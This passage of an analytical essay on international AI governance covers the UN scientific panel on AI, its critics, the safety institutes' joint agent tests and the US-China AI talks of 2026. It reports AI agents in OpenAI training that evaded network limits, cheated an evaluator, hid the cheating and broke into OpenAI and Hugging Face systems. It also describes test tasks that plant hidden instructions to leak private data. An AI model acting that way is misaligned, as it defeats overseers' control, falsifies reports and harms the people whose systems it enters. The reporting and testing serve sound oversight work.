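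The panel also comes close to making recommendations. It describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, states and scientists, and writes that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help poorer countries. These suggestions are mild, but a UN panel that speaks well of UN projects is easy to criticise. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration but UN’s Vision Entrenches It* objects that a country could use such money to build data centres that still depend on American chips, cloud services and models. The panel itself makes much the same point about dependence, so the disagreement is mainly over whether the fund would reduce it.

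### The brief on an AI agent incident

On 21 September 2026 the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on a single event. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around limits on their network access. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The agents did all of this without anyone directing the individual steps.

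The panel's members had no power to investigate the incident themselves, so they relied on the two companies' disclosures, earlier research, and an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Air accident investigators, by contrast, can usually demand records and examine the wreckage. The panel could still compare the incident with the wider literature, which neither company had much reason to do in public.

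*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, offers two interpretations of the event. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, so that the agents deliberately break safety instructions and hide it. Bengio said that the three conditions researchers had long warned about had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

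The two readings are compatible, and a government could respond to both by requiring better containment and more research on training. But fixing the security failures would be less reassuring on the second reading, because a more capable agent might find a way around the improved defences. The panel concluded only that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

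The members again made no recommendations. They described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and left governments to choose. They also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This is a strong argument for an international reporting system, even if the panel may not recommend one.

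The agents' conduct came close to two of the red lines in a statement that scientists signed in Beijing in 2024, one on autonomous cyberattacks and the other on misleading the people in charge. Whether it crossed them depends on how much harm counts as serious and how often a system must deceive people to be doing so "consistently", and no institution is responsible for deciding either question.

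### Expertise and political balance

Critics of the UN panel disagree about whether it is too close to governments or not close enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that scientists lose credibility if governments interfere, but governments may ignore the work if they have no part in it. Developing countries wanted states to have some way to guide the panel, which richer countries fiercely opposed.

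The richer countries mostly got what they wanted. The findings of the UN's AI panel need no approval from the UN or its members, whereas governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line. The AI panel can therefore publish faster and more bluntly. But governments find it harder to disown a summary they have approved, and none has approved the AI panel's findings.

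A purely technical panel might also have had deeper knowledge of frontier AI. The selection rules reserved no places for people who had built or tested the most advanced models, and with 37 nationalities among 40 members, there can't be many from the few countries where that work happens. Defenders can reply that the panel synthesises research rather than conducting it, and that much of its subject is AI's effects in hospitals, schools and labour markets. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone’s Future* contrasts the panel with a G7 meeting where heads of state met technology executives while everyone else looked on. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praises the members for reaching broad consensus on core issues so quickly. These replies justify the panel's makeup better for the report's chapters on society than for a brief about misaligned agents, which needed specialists.

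Many people with the right expertise work for companies. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four members of the UN's AI panel whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. They include a research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). Before the UN settled the panel's rules, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended appointing experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Companies would have advised through a separate council, and each working group could have included up to three specialists with industry ties. That design would have used company employees' knowledge while keeping them away from the final text.

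The panel's funding raises similar doubts. The resolution gave the panel no budget beyond the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, contributed to the first report. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI’s Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* objects that the panel named these donors but didn't say how much they gave, how it limits their influence, or how it decides what to write when members can't agree. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

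The panel has some protection because its members promise not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, and resolution 79/325 requires them to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms. But the resolution requires the UN to publish only the voluntary contributions, not these disclosures. Publishing the disclosures and adding a rule for recording dissent would answer much of this criticism with little effort. Governments share the blame for the missing rules because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, they couldn't agree on detailed principles for the panel and settled for a vague resolution.

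### The definition of AI

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a different complaint, that the panel's definition of AI leaves people out. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives". It dropped that phrase in 2023, and the European Union's AI Act still describes AI as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor design. It describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and that learn from experience. Salvaggio thinks such language shifts attention from the company that built a system to what the system might do, and that policymakers will copy this wording.

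Someone who reads the whole report is unlikely to conclude that no one is responsible for AI. Elsewhere in it, the panel traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment, in a passage that Salvaggio acknowledges. The panel also writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release.

People tend to quote definitions without the rest of the report, though, so the wording still matters. A country drafting its first AI law could borrow the UN's definition and end up with little in the law about developers. The panel could have added the words "that people design" and still described what happened at OpenAI, where engineers designed the agents and the tests but didn't choose the agents' steps.

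### Overlap between the reports

All four scientists who convened the first International Dialogue sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. One of them, Bengio, also chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, led the scientific work on the first full International AI Safety Report. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report for several of its main claims, including the evidence dilemma.

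Four documents with the same warning can look like four independent findings, even though they partly overlap. This overlap also takes experts' time and gives officials several long reports to read on the same subject.

The groups say they do different jobs. Casper and Mindermann present the Singapore Consensus as a research agenda to accompany the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel claims to be the only standing UN body with a mandate to assess AI regularly, and it covers benefits, human rights and economic effects as well as safety. Reusing an existing assessment also made sense for people who had only a few months to write.

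The UN panel's agreement is also worth more than another statement from the safety community. Most of its 40 members don't specialise in catastrophic risk, and they include experts on children's use of technology, African languages and medicine. They still agreed to warn that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking. Bengio may have influenced them, but any of the other 39 members could have objected.

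### Speed

The climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment cycle, which would be too slow to be useful for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that the working groups of the UN's AI panel report every six months and publish extra reports on urgent topics. The General Assembly required only one report a year but allowed the extra ones. The International AI Safety Report also added two short updates in late 2025, between its main editions.

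The brief on the OpenAI incident appeared soon after the events and less than three months after the preliminary report, which is quick for an international body. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel released this one as an "advance unedited version". An early mistake about an incident could damage the panel's reputation for years, particularly with governments that already distrust it. The panel labels the text as provisional and keeps earlier versions online, which is a reasonable compromise.

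Even a fast panel can only summarise others' published work. The annual report will lag behind the newest models, and the next one isn't due until the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI governance in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

### Governance functions

The four groups have concentrated on the tasks for which scientists need the least help from states.

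| Function | International Dialogues | Singapore Consensus | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence for governments | Briefly, to support proposals | Briefly, to justify priorities | Main task | Main task |
| Setting research priorities | Some | Main task | Lists gaps in the evidence | Lists gaps in the evidence |
| Drafting standards | Broad red lines | Ten principles for AI agents | No | No |
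| Recommending policy | Yes | Mostly avoids it | No | Describes options |
| Studying incidents | No | No | Summarises published cases | One brief, using other people's investigations |
| Inspecting developers or states | No | No | No | No |
| Making or enforcing rules | No | No | No | No |

The assessment of AI risks is the most complete part of this work. A government without its own AI experts can now read a free and fairly current account of the risks, and the UN has published the account's executive summary in six languages. Standards are less advanced, because somebody still has to turn principles such as "human oversight" into tests that a company can pass or fail.

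None of these groups can make a developer hand over a model or an accident record, so they all depend on companies for much of what they know about frontier AI. Governments could change that without a treaty by requiring companies to report serious incidents and giving the UN panel access to the reports. The gap on military AI would be harder to fill because Resolution 79/325 excludes it from the panel's mandate. The panel interprets the exclusion as also covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military domain.

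## Whether governments have acted on the science

The case for expert influence also depends on governments listening to scientists, even when that means giving something up. Since 2024, governments have set up a network of testing institutes, an American–Chinese dialogue and a UN forum, all similar to what scientists had asked for. This is weak evidence that scientists influenced them, because governments had other reasons for each step. Stronger evidence would be official documents that rely on scientists' work, diplomats borrowing their wording, or an official's account of being persuaded by them.

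### The network of safety institutes

Scientists' influence is easiest to see where governments hired them to do the work. In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar government offices launched a network in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) planned shared research, common testing practices, common ways of interpreting test results, and help for other countries to take part. The members said their understanding of the risks would draw on "the broader scientific community". They qualified all four plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the statement obliged them to do very little.

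In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities and announces that Britain will coordinate the network's work. The new name omits "safety", which Britain and the United States had already dropped from their own institutes' names. Measurement is a narrower aim but may be easier to sustain, because a government that opposes regulation can still want to know what a model does.

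The network finished its first guide to good practice in 2026, when it met in Seoul alongside another large machine learning conference. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guide, which advises independent evaluators on how to choose a test, make results comparable, bring out a model's best performance and keep useful records. The guide builds on a document from NIST, the American standards agency, so one government's technical work has become voluntary advice that ten members share.

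### The joint tests

The network has also tested models together. After a first exercise in San Francisco, a second tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third exercise tested agents, and the European Commission says the network published the results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver.

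In the third test, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), Britain led a part on cyberattacks, and Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. For Singapore's part, two models acting as agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools that could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send somebody's private data to a stranger. In a few, the user asked for something risky without realising it, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password. An agent passed if it refused the malicious tasks, ignored the hidden instructions, and either did the risky tasks safely or asked the user what to do.

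The larger, closed-weight model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. The smaller, open model averaged 23 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and topics, but the gap suggests that a model may help to commit fraud even if it refuses to describe it.

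These pass rates make the agents look more dangerous than they were. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools, and in English about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed in execution. The samples were also small. A pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156) ≈ 0.04, or four percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be eight points higher or lower. The institutes found no consistent pattern across languages.

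Two other models graded the agents' work, and people graded it independently. The better of the two graders disagreed with the people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, usually because it was too lenient. For example, the graders classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, although people had recognised it as malicious.

People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. The institutes therefore had to develop shared standards of evidence as they went.

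The test is also the most concrete link between published research and government work. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, and nearly all the others came from seven public benchmarks. One of these, Agent-SafetyBench, comes from Tsinghua University and supplied about a fifth of the tasks, so Chinese academics helped to shape a test run by governments whose network doesn't include China. But the published results identify the models only as A and B, so no regulator could act on the scores. The institutes say their main purpose was to improve the method.

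### China and the United States in the network

China attended the Bletchley Park summit but did not sign the 2024 Seoul statement that led to the network, and it has never been a member. Its safety association, CnAISDA, is a group of existing institutions rather than a single government testing office, so it would not fit easily into the network. Chinese evaluators can still use the methods in the network's guide.

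The United States belongs to the network but was the only member that didn't take part in the agent test, and it is also missing from Australia's list of participants in the language test. The agent test therefore included neither the United States nor China, the countries that build the most capable models. Joint testing may lead allies to trust one another's results, but an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need tests that both accept.

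### What the two governments wrote down

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI directly since 2024. They have often said more than they put in writing.

| Meeting | In writing | Said by officials | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries | Each side described its concerns | Any joint work |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both summaries affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Little more | How either side would check |
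| Beijing, May 2026 | China announced an AI dialogue | President Trump said he had raised cybersecurity | Dates and topics |
| Washington, September 2026 | Both governments announced a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The US proposed a notification system | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China called for AI to stay under human control | A US official reported agreement on military AI | How the agreement would work |

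The U.S. National Security Council and State Department led the American side of the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's science ministry and several regulators supported the Chinese delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander say the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to include both senior officials and technical experts.

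The nuclear statement from Lima is the clearest written commitment, but it added little to US policy, because the United States, Britain and France had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for years, which may have helped persuade Beijing to agree, but the official summaries don't mention those discussions and no link can be shown.

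### From Beijing to Washington

After the May 2026 Trump-Xi summit, China announced a dialogue but gave no time frame. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* was published. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the summit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Quartz (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement to hold talks and then made no further public comment for some time.

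By July, officials were planning US-China talks for September under the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. One consultant expected the two countries to try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, Bessent said that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, note that Bessent didn't explain how the system would work.

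The written result came a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same, but it schedules the exchange "by" November and calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

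The channel's usefulness will depend on those details. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and breaks into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing could ask whether the attack was deliberate, but officials in Washington couldn't answer without the company's records and people able to interpret them. An analyst interviewed by Lim and Kok says one missing element is the involvement of private companies. Lim and Kok also recall that American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that, without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process". Scientists in the safety institutes could do that work if their governments let them.

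### The Shenzhen meeting

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves a target in five seconds.

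Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that any shared position on AI had limits.

### Why the governments talked

Cyber incidents explain the timing better than scientific agreement does. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that concern rose in both countries after Anthropic released Mythos in April, a month before the Beijing summit. The break-in at Hugging Face became public in the summer, too late to explain the May agreement but in time to make an incident channel seem urgent. The UN panel's brief on that break-in can't have prompted the American proposal, because the panel published it on 21 September,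 the day after Bessent described the proposal.

Engineers tested Mythos to find out what it could do, and investigators worked out what OpenAI's agents had done. Officials could get this evidence through companies and national agencies, without any agreement among scientists in different countries.

Trade bargaining probably helped as well. China's list of eight summit outcomes includes both the AI dialogue and an arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and Bessent handled both trade and AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, and a communication channel is easy for two leaders to announce. But trade doesn't easily explain why they chose AI as a subject.

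Some Americans had a more competitive motive for talks. Jeannette Chu, a former diplomat whom Chow quotes, values dialogue because Washington can learn from it where China is going with AI and where China is vulnerable. A government could want talks for this reason even if it thought the scientists' warnings were exaggerated.

The advisers with the best-documented access are executives. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, joined President Trump's delegation in May, and ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump consulted him again in September. According to the German Marshall Fund, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk were due to attend the state dinner for Xi. Both had supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to pace frontier development. In his essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China but also for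 continued chip restrictions, and China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering". Beijing seems to take safety warnings much less seriously when they come with a plan to hold China back.

### Wording and precedent

The incident channel resembles a proposal from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants urged countries in 2024 to prepare together for AI emergencies. But officials could have thought of it without the scientists, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to that hotline.

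The Chinese phrase "always under human control" is easier to trace. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China included the phrase in its summary of the September talks and repeated it in its account of the Shenzhen meeting. Ethical norms issued in 2021 by an expert committee under China's science ministry express the same idea in nearly the same words. Xue Lan, who chaired the committee, later signed statements from the International Dialogues. This looks like Haas's mechanism operating inside one government, with the state adopting an adviser's language. However, the norms came out two years before the first International Dialogue, so they aren't evidence that the cross-border network supplied the wording. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to favor the word "control".

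No official in either country seems to have publicly credited an international group of scientists with the September agreement. This is only weak evidence that scientists had no influence, because lists of summit outcomes rarely name advisers, and much of what is known about the Soviet–American scientists of the 1980s comes from their later accounts. Kalish found that rivalry sidelined the safety coalition, but that finding covers only the years up to 2024. Cross-border scientific agreement may have influenced the 2026 talks, but this remains unproven.

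### The UN Global Dialogue

The link between science and diplomacy is much easier to document at the UN, because the General Assembly made it a formal requirement. The resolution that created the UN's scientific panel also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other groups discuss cooperation and share what has worked. The panel must present its annual report there. The Dialogue is open to all 193 UN members, covers only non-military AI and can't make binding rules.

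The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI informed the discussion. Scientists therefore had a guaranteed audience of governments, which the International Dialogues on AI Safety cannot offer. But the panel had published its report only that month, which left ministries little time to study it, and governments can discuss a report without changing their policies. A stronger sign of influence would be a state citing the report when it adopted a rule it had previously resisted.

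### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials said it would encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI, and coordinate rules and standards. Its mandate covers development as well as safety, which makes it attractive to governments that feel excluded from Western initiatives.

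At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These nations have not necessarily joined the organisation, so the figure indicates support for China rather than membership. The United States is less enthusiastic about global institutions, and China can gain influence by offering one.

That motive alone is enough to explain the proposal, and no direct link to scientists' work can be shown. Chinese researchers who advise the government may have supported it, and the organisation could eventually give them a place to draft standards with colleagues from poorer countries. It would do less to improve relations between China and the United States unless the United States joined or agreed to recognise its tests.
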